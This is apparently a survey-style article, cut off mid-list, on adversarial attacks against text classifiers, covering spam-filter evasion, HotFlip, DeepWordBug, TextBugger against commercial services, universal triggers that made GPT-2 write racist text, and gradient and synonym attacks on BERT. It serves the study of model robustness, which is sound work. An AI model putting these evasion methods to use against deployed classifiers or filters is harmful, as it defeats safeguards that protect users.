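# Adversarial examples against Transformer text classifiers, and how large language models changed the question

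## Text classifiers and adversarial examples: the background (2004 to 2017)

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err even though the correct answer has not changed. From about 2018, researchers studied how small changes to a text could cause such errors in classifiers built on BERT, a neural network that Google released that year, and how to prevent those errors. Large language models, which write text and follow instructions, later shifted the concern from wrong labels to harmful outputs. But most of the field's ideas predate BERT. Spammers and spam filter developers had encountered the problem by 2004, and the term "adversarial example" comes from a 2013 paper about images.

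### How a classifier gets from words to a probability

Before BERT can process a film review such as "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night," a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word is split into several. The program also puts a special classification token in front of every input. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training (768 of them in BERT's base version). To this list BERT adds a second that encodes the token's position in the text, and a third that matters only when the input is a pair of sentences.

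These vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, twelve in the base version. BERT is a Transformer, a network design whose central operation is attention, and *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020) gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. These form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and dₖ is the length of a key. Multiplying one token's query by every token's key gives a set of weights, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. The vector for "rent" therefore carries information about the "wouldn't" before it and the "dollar" after it.

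At the top of the stack the classifier uses only one vector, the one that belongs to the classification token. The classification head multiplies it by a small matrix of weights, which gives one score per label. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose the scores for the review are 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" (invented numbers). Then

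p(negative) = e² / (e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 7.39 / 7.76 ≈ 0.95

and the classifier outputs "negative" with 95% probability. To flip the label, an attacker has to find an edit that closes the gap of 3 between the two scores.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, BERT learned from unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in all, mainly by guessing tokens that the training program had hidden (15% of each text). Fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of one task. For a two-label task, the head adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million, but fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, old and new. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper with at most an hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's machine learning processors. The base model reached 93.5% accuracy on a standard test of sentences from film reviews after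 fine-tuning on about 67,000 labelled examples.

The design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, describes the same head on the same token. It also reports that the single vector is a known bottleneck, because the head never receives the useful information in the other tokens and the middle layers.

### Adversarial examples in images

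Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an expectation that looked safe. If a network labels an image x correctly, it should give the same label to x + r for any change r whose size stays below some small number ε, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn one object into another. They tested this by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

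minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. This method found a change that caused a misclassification for every network and image they tried. A network called AlexNet labelled one set of pictures correctly but labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

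Two further findings suggested that the problem was systematic. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, only reduced it to 51%. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. Many altered images also transferred, meaning that a second network trained from scratch on different data misclassified them too.

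A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster attack. Consider a score that is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. Shift each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. No pixel has moved by more than ε, yet the effect grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a shift of 0.007 in each adds up to more than a thousand times the average weight. Their argument was that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work, with the gradient (the rate at which the network's training error changes as each pixel changes) in place of the weights:

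x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the training error. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, an image that the network had called "panda" with 57.7% confidence became "gibbon" with 99.3%. A person looking at the two pictures finds no difference.

Given a correctly labelled image x, an adversarial example is any image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. When ε is so small that the change is invisible, nobody has to check whether the correct label has changed, so a computer can count successful attacks automatically.

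### Why the definition fails for text

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust one slightly, as they can the brightness of a pixel. They can compute a gradient for the word embeddings and nudge them, but Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that the nudged vector generally matches no word. The attacker has to replace one real word with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of that replacement.

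The other, deeper difficulty is that any change to a text is visible, and a single word can reverse the meaning. Counting altered words does not help because, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, two edits of equal size can leave one text much as it was and make another mean the opposite. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review changes one word, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". For text, then, no ε guarantees that the correct answer stays the same.

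Researchers put a measure of similarity in its place. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the two conditions that became usual. For a classifier F and an original text x, an altered text x′ counts as an adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

where Sim is a function that scores the likeness of two texts between 0 and 1. The letter ε has switched roles here, from a ceiling on distance to a floor under similarity. Jin and colleagues also wanted people to give the altered text the same label as before, to find the same meaning in it and to find it natural and grammatical. A program cannot check any of that directly. It relies on Sim, which is typically the output of another neural network, and a pair of texts can clear the threshold and still differ in meaning. How often that happened was a matter of dispute from 2020 on.

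*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some keep the text looking similar, for example by adding a typo or two, while others try to keep its meaning, for example by substituting synonyms. A spelling checker can undo many of the typos, which is one reason to consider synonyms harder to defend against.

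### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want the classifier to output any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and these goals are the same when there are only two labels. The attacker may be allowed to change letters, words or whole sentences.

The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the most practical difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs. Probabilities in the output help a good deal, because an attacker who sees "negative" fall from 95% to 80% after an edit knows the edit helped. If the model returns only the label, the attacker sees no change until the label flips. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this problem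 by building adversarial examples against their own model and hoping they also work on the target.

Two easily confused measures of success recur throughout the literature. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the model misclassifies. After-attack accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no such version. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews, of which the classifier labels 157 correctly. The attack skips the other 43 because the model already misclassifies them. It succeeds on 128 of the 157 and fails on 29.

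- Attack success rate: 128 / 157 = 81.5%
- After-attack accuracy: 29 / 200 = 14.5%

Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy do not always rank models in the same order. A worse classifier might get only 100 of the 200 right before the attack and the same 29 right after it. The success rate against it would be 71%, so it would look more robust, but its after-attack accuracy would still be 14.5%. The success rate is lower because the classifier made more mistakes before the attack, which left fewer correct predictions to attack.

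Both figures also depend on the attack. A search can miss adversarial examples that exist, so after-attack accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. For the same reason, papers usually report how many words an attack changed and how many queries it needed, alongside its success rate. In TextAttack's case, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and needed about 33 queries per review.

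### Spam filters, 2004

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces research on adversarial examples to studies of spam filters in 2004, about ten years before the work on images that is commonly believed to have started it. Those studies showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a simple classifier while leaving the message readable.

The filters of the time mostly added up evidence word by word. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, computes

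log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. A word that is commoner in legitimate mail contributes a negative term, wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it. The programmer Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a mailing list, named this as the weakness: such filters accept a "hammy" word (one typical of legitimate mail, or "ham") no matter where it appears. Weeks earlier, at a conference on spam at MIT, he had presented a way to discover which words those were for one particular filter, after sending himself some 10,000 messages. That was a lot of work for one inbox. It made more sense against a large organisation whose members all shared a filter, as Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, observed the same year.

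Wittel and Wu tried a simpler attack, appending common English words to a short spam message. With 100 such words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, let none through, so the attack's success depended partly on the filter.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much feedback from a spam filter helped an attacker. They trained two kinds of filter on half a million labelled messages from Hotmail users. An attacker who sent no test messages, and chose words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam, had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spammers had already used them that they had become a sign of spam. Retraining the filter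 frequently helped in preliminary tests.

These attacks all fit the general definition of an adversarial example, since spam with 30 extra words is still spam. But the spammer doesn't need to meet a similarity threshold, because the recipient never sees the original message. The altered message works however odd it looks, as long as the recipient can still understand the advertisement.

### Neural networks for text, 2016 and 2017

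In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted the gradient method from images to text. They attacked a recurrent network trained to label film reviews. Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and were standard before the Transformer. For a given word in the review, the white-box attack computed the direction in which the embedding should move to reduce the probability of the current label. It could only use the 10,000 words in the vocabulary, so it picked the one whose embedding lay closest to that direction, swapped it in, and repeated this on other words until the label flipped.

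The attack made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one review, it replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network classified "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive. Wang and colleagues later submitted the original and altered sentences to a commercial sentiment service, which also rated the original negative and the altered version positive.

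The 100% should be discounted somewhat because the attack was tested on the reviews the network had trained on. Before the attack, the network labelled all of these correctly, but only 78% of new ones. The altered sentence is also plainly broken English. More seriously, the method could replace the word that made a review negative, in which case the new label might be correct. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

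Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by selecting a span of the text. They ended each paragraph with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, and changed nothing else, so the correct answer stayed the same. One paragraph reports that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who did so. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", one of the systems answered "Jeff Dean".

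To build such sentences, a program changed the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, then combined it with a made-up answer to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar. The attack tried up to five versions and kept the most damaging. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the true one, fell from 75% to 36%. Another method used a search that queried the model's probabilities to fit a ten-word string of gibberish to each example, and it brought four of the systems down to 7%.

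Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they tested their altered texts on people. When they added one randomly chosen sentence, without access to the model, human scores dropped by 3.4 points and the four main systems' scores dropped by about 32. They also checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer. These checks are much better evidence than a similarity score that the correct answer had not changed.

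It is evidence of a different fault from the one in image classifiers, however. An image classifier that labels a panda a gibbon after an invisible change to the pixels is oversensitive, because it reacts to a change that doesn't matter. Jia and Liang called the systems they tested overstable, because they failed to react to differences that did matter, such as the one between Super Bowl XXXIII and Champ Bowl XXXIV. They wrote that the textual counterpart of the invisible pixel change would be a paraphrase, but they decided against using paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so a program could not produce them reliably. From 2018 on, researchers tried paraphrasing despite this difficulty, attacking classifiers by replacing words with synonyms.

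## Finding word and letter changes with the model's gradient (2017 to 2021)

An attacker who wants to replace or misspell a word has to decide which word to change and what to put in its place. Trying every option is slow because each one requires running the classifier again, and a 200-token review with a 30,000-token vocabulary allows six million single replacements. With white-box access, the attacker can estimate the effect of each of the six million replacements after running the classifier just once forwards, to get its prediction, and once backwards, to get the gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this, and many later gradient-guided searches over tokens are based on its method.

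### How a gradient ranks discrete swaps

As with pixels, the gradient gives the rate at which the training error J, also called the loss, rises as each coordinate of a word's embedding increases. A small nudge along it seldom lands on another word, but every replacement word has an embedding too, so a swap is also a movement, from one point to another. If token i has the embedding eᵢ and the candidate v has the embedding eᵥ, then

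change in J ≈ (eᵥ − eᵢ) · ∇J

where ∇J is the gradient at eᵢ and the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the attacker wants the candidate with the highest score. One backward pass yields the gradient at every position in the text, and after that each candidate costs only a little arithmetic.

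Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the score in a slightly different form. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector x, a list with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Changing a to b subtracts 1 at position a and adds 1 at position b, so the estimated change in the loss is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. A network turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up a row in a table, so ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b · ∇J and the two formulas give the same number.

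Suppose an attacker is considering replacing "great" with "fine" or "superb" in a film review that a classifier correctly labels positive. Suppose also that embeddings have two coordinates instead of 768, with "great" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.6, −0.4) and "superb" at (1.1, 0.3). The gradient at "great" is (0.5, −1.0).

- "fine": (−0.4 × 0.5) + (−0.6 × −1.0) = +0.40
- "superb": (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.1 × −1.0) = −0.05

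The attacker tries "fine" first. By this estimate, "superb" would make the classifier slightly more confident in the correct label.

The estimate can be wrong, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at "great", and the slope may change on the way to "fine". Suppose the loss curves downwards, so that the true change is the estimate minus the squared distance travelled. The squared distance is 0.52 for "fine" and 0.02 for "superb", which makes the true changes −0.12 and −0.07. Neither word helps the attacker, and "fine", which had the higher estimate, lowers the loss more. Changing several words at once adds another error, since the gradient for each word is calculated with the other words unchanged. The attacker therefore uses the estimate only to choose what to try, and runs the classifier on the altered text to see whether the label has flipped.

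Ebrahimi's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), tested how well the gradient shortcut approximates running the model on every change. On a model that translated German into English, the rank correlation between the estimated and true increases in loss was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the changes in the same order. A second test, on short texts averaging 44 characters, compared the gradient search with an exhaustive search that ran the classifier on every possible change. With a single edit, the exhaustive search flipped the classifier's label on 59% of the texts and the gradient search on 34%. Both eventually flipped every text, but the gradient search was about 90 times faster.

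### Letters were easier to attack than words

HotFlip mainly attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier combined convolutional and recurrent layers and was not a Transformer. It was trained on AG News, a dataset used in much of this literature, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories. HotFlip could replace, insert or delete letters, and it treated an insertion as a series of replacements that moved every later letter of the word one place along. It searched for changes with beam search, keeping the ten most promising partial solutions and extending each of them.

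The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories while changing at most 10% of the characters, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels that the classifier gave with at least 90% confidence. When they accepted any confidence above 50%, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto changed its label from "world" (57% confidence) to "science and technology" (95%). According to the thesis, the same number of random edits succeeded 2.7% of the time.

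People coped with the changes far better than the network did. On a sample of 600 stories, half of them altered, crowdworkers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered ones. The network may have done worse because it represented altered words as similar to unrelated ones. After "local" was changed to "loral", for example, the nearest words in the network's internal space included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the five nearest.

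Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words to fool a convolutional classifier of film reviews. To preserve the meaning, they required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.8). They also left function words such as "the" unchanged. This produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, "good" became "terrific" in a hostile review. They concluded that word swaps posed less of a threat than letter edits. The result depends heavily on the rules, which the later attacks on BERT relaxed.

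### Misspellings and the "unknown" word

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), divides an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of permitted edits, a search method and a set of constraints. Attacks that look very different often differ in only one of these parts. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug a month after HotFlip. DeepWordBug also edits letters, but it is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's output scores.

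DeepWordBug first ranks the words by importance. One of its scoring rules replaces a word with the token for "unknown" and measures how far the score of the current label falls. Another compares the scores for the text from that word to the end, with and without the word. The program then edits words in ranked order, either swapping two neighbouring letters in each word or replacing, deleting or inserting one letter. "Artist" might become "Artsit" or "Arxist".

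Such small edits work because many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary, with an embedding for each entry and one shared embedding for everything else. A reader can tell that "Artsit" means "Artist", but the classifier gets the same vector as for any other string it doesn't know. A random typo nearly always has this effect, because there are about eight billion strings of seven letters and a typical dictionary has no more than 50,000 words of all lengths. The choice of edit hardly matters, and Gao and colleagues found little difference between them. BERT seldom uses an "unknown" token, since it can split an unfamiliar word into pieces, but the pieces of a misspelt word are not the token it learned for the correct spelling.

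Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets. With the best scoring rule, it removed an average of 68% of the original accuracy of a recurrent network that read words. On a set of emails, accuracy at telling spam from legitimate mail fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. A convolutional network that read characters, and so didn't need words to be in a dictionary, still lost 48% of its accuracy.

The limit of 30 edits was loose, and the program used all of them even if the label had already flipped. That changed about 16% of the words in the emails, which averaged 190 words. In AG News stories, which average 41 words, it could put a typo in nearly three out of four words. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that too many misspellings can destroy the meaning, which is a reasonable objection when so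 many words are changed. However, Gao and colleagues reported that five edits were already enough to fool the classifier on many texts.

Their black-box rules also did much better than a white-box baseline that picked the words with the largest gradients. On two-label restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the gradient baseline reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 88.4%, and the best black-box rule reduced it to 34.5%. Gao and colleagues took this to mean that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. This is compatible with HotFlip's success, because the size of a gradient describes how sensitive the loss is to small movements of a word in any direction, whereas HotFlip's score also uses the position of the replacement. An attacker who plans to turn a word into "unknown" learns more by trying "unknown" in its place and looking at the result.

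### TextBugger and the commercial services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, applied the misspelling attack to commercial services. Their program can edit a word in five ways: put a space inside it, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a lookalike or a keyboard neighbour (such as "o" with "0"), or replace the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. The black-box version first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then scores each word in them by measuring the effect of deleting it. For each word it tries all five edits and keeps the most damaging. It stops when the label flips, and gives up if a neural network's similarity score for the original and edited texts falls to 0.8 or below.

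The table gives results for sentiment services from four large providers on IMDB film reviews, which average about 216 words. The last column gives the success rate after Li and colleagues ran the altered reviews through a commercial spelling checker.

| Service | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
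| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |

An attack on Amazon's service took under five seconds per review on average. In one case, changing three words to "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k" changed a review's score from 100% negative to 89% positive. Attacks on services that detect abusive comments succeeded somewhat less often, at 60.1% against Google's Perspective and 82.1% against ParallelDots. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

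In a study with 297 crowdworkers, people correctly labeled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. They noticed 30% of the planted errors and 38% of the errors already in the texts.

*ReinforceBug* (2021), a later attack paper, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests, and concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. In Twitter posts, TextBugger also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses, and a spammer gains little from a message whose link no longer works. The two sets of tests used different texts and classifiers, so both figures may be right. But the low rate of word changes that Li and colleagues measured on long film reviews does not carry over to every kind of text.

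The spelling checker cut the attack's success rate by more than half on all four services in the table, but it corrected fewer than 10% of the edits that replaced a whole word. Li and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could respond by replacing whole words more often.

### One phrase for many inputs

HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger all search for new changes for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal trigger, a short phrase that causes the same error when added to the start of almost any input. Once someone has found a trigger, other people can use it without access to the model.

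The search is HotFlip with an average. It starts from a dummy phrase such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts, say positive film reviews, and computes the loss for the label that the attacker wants, "negative". It then averages the gradient at each trigger word over the whole batch and looks for the token v that minimises

(eᵥ − eᵢ) · average ∇L

Here L is the loss for the wrong label, so the attacker minimises the score. The program runs the model on the few candidates with the lowest scores, keeps the one that works best, and repeats with new batches until the phrase stops changing. Wallace and colleagues also tried changing the embedding slightly and taking the nearest real word, roughly as Papernot and colleagues had done, but HotFlip's estimate converged faster.

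The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" against a recurrent classifier of film review sentences. Putting these three words in front of positive sentences lowered accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express sentiment, which ruled out obvious triggers such as "amazing" in front of a negative review. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive sentences was 46% with a single word and 13% with ten.

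The largest effects came in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on implied sentences from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three models tested, including one that had played no part in the search. Some of these answers may not be errors, since "nobody" is a negation and a reader might also see a contradiction. That reasoning applies less to "championship", which brought accuracy on the same sentences below 1%.

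Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. For each word they computed its pointwise mutual information with a label,

log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would produce. "Nobody" ranked first of all words for the label "contradiction". The models had learned that the word alone was good evidence of a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues could even skip the gradient and take words from the top of this list: putting "no" in front left one model with an accuracy of 2.26% on implied sentences. A trigger of this kind exposes a shortcut that many models trained on the same data will share, which helps to explain why it transfers so well.

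The triggers were less reliable in question answering. One trigger made a reading comprehension system answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions that began with "where", regardless of what the paragraph contained. The only Transformer that Wallace and colleagues attacked was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues a text rather than classifying it. A nonsensical sequence of six tokens led its smallest version to write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and the same sequence worked almost as often on a version three times the size.

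A string like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules would catch such ungrammatical phrases. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already described a way to generate triggers that people find more natural, so awkward grammar is not a reliable sign of an attack.

### Optimising probabilities instead of words

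HotFlip's weakness is the jump from one word to another, over which the slope may change. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoided the jump during the search by optimising a probability distribution over tokens. For every position in the text, their attack keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The search begins with most of the probability on the original token. The classifier then receives a blend of embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

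e(π) = Σᵥ πᵥ eᵥ

In the earlier example, mixing 90% "great" with 10% "fine" gives the point (0.96, 0.14), which is not the embedding of any word. Moving a share δ of the probability from token i to token v changes the loss by about δ (eᵥ − eᵢ) · ∇J, which is HotFlip's score multiplied by δ. For δ = 0.1, the estimated change is +0.04. Under the curved loss, where the full swap lowered the loss by 0.12, this small step raises it by about 0.035, close to the estimate. The attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat, as in attacks on images.

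The attacker ultimately needs real text, but a blend of tokens that fools the classifier may not correspond to any text that also fools it. Guo and colleagues therefore added random noise to the scores at each step, using Gumbel-softmax. A temperature setting controls how close each noisy blend comes to a single token. After 100 steps, the program samples up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong.

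The quantity that the search minimises has three parts:

margin loss + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

The first part of the loss is the margin loss, max(s_correct − s_other + κ, 0), where s_correct is the classifier's score for the correct label and s_other is the highest score among the other labels. It reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by κ. The second part uses a language model to penalise unlikely sequences of words. Without it, the output tended to contain fragments such as "accessrage". The third part compares the vectors that a Transformer computes for the tokens of the original and altered texts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three parts.

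Guo and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a multilingual Transformer called XLM, using 1,000 test texts per task. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. Generating each adversarial example took about 20 seconds.

The distribution also helps an attacker who has no access to the target model's internals. Guo and colleagues optimised it against GPT-2 and tried the resulting texts on BERT, which returned only a label. On AG News, this cut BERT's accuracy to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries. The strongest of three black-box substitution attacks they ran for comparison cut it to 10.6%, but took 213 queries and needed BERT's probabilities. The same texts worked on other Transformers, though less well in some cases. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, kept 17.4% accuracy on IMDB.

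*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) describes this method as the only earlier white-box attack on Transformers that its authors knew of. That description leaves out the 2019 gradient search against GPT-2, but it gives a fair idea of how few such attacks there were on classifiers. The method can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and a 200-token text with BERT's vocabulary requires six million adjustable scores.

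Changes in meaning are a more serious problem. The similarity scores were mostly above 0.8 when Guo and colleagues attacked a model directly, but on AG News they fell to 0.69 when they transferred the attack from GPT-2 to BERT. Some of the published examples also change what the text says. In one, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier stopped calling it a contradiction of a sentence about water quality limits. In another, the European Union's accession talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona. The classifier may therefore have been right to change its answer on some of the texts counted as errors in the 2.5% accuracy figure.

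HotFlip's score also has uses other than attacks. *OutFlip* (2021) applies it to words, with limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate out-of-domain training sentences. Other researchers later used gradient-guided search to measure whether larger models are harder to fool. In 2023, researchers used the same family of search to attack chat models.

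## Synonym attacks on BERT (2018 to 2020)

HotFlip needs the classifier's gradient, and it found few word swaps that changed the label when strict rules required the swaps to preserve meaning. From 2018, researchers built attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms until the label changed. These attacks needed only the classifier's output probabilities and succeeded on most texts.

The number of combinations makes this hard. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that a text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has

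(T + 1)ᵂ − 1

altered versions. For a 20-word sentence with four substitutes per word, that is about 95 trillion. An attacker who has to submit each version to the classifier can try a few thousand at most, so every attack needs a way of choosing which ones to try.

### A genetic algorithm that rewrites reviews

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text and measures the fitness of each as the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. For a negative review, a version that the classifier rates 40% likely to be positive is fitter than one it rates 30% likely.

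To create the first 60 versions, the program replaces one word of the original text at a time, in four steps:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It looks up the eight nearest words in a table of embeddings and discards any that are too far away.
3. A language model ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four.
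4. The program tries these on the classifier and keeps the one that raises the wrong label's probability the most.

Each new generation keeps the fittest version from the last one unchanged. The program fills the other 59 places with children, drawing pairs of parents with a preference for fitter ones. A child takes each word at random from either parent and then goes through the four steps again. If one parent has "horrific" in place of "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" in place of "kids", the child may inherit both changes. The search succeeds as soon as the classifier mislabels any version, and it fails after 20 generations or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words.

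Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that labelled IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. They cut the reviews to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. When they dropped the population and repeated the four steps on a single version, the attack succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier was 78% confident that it was negative. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and changed two other words, the classifier rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

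The attack had a lower success rate, 70%, on natural language inference. It could alter only the second sentence of each pair, and those sentences averaged nine words, which left little to change.

Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated each altered review against its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues interpreted this as a small difference, although 2.23 is closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar".

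### Embeddings that separate synonyms from antonyms

A word's nearest neighbours are useful to the attacker only if they mean the same thing as the original word, and in ordinary embeddings they often don't. Embeddings such as the widely used GloVe are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

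The genetic attack therefore used a method from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. They had a different purpose, which was to stop dialogue systems from confusing cheap restaurants with expensive ones. They took existing embeddings, defined the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine similarity, and adjusted the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

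- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which vanishes once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself
- for each pair of words that were close together at the start, any increase in d

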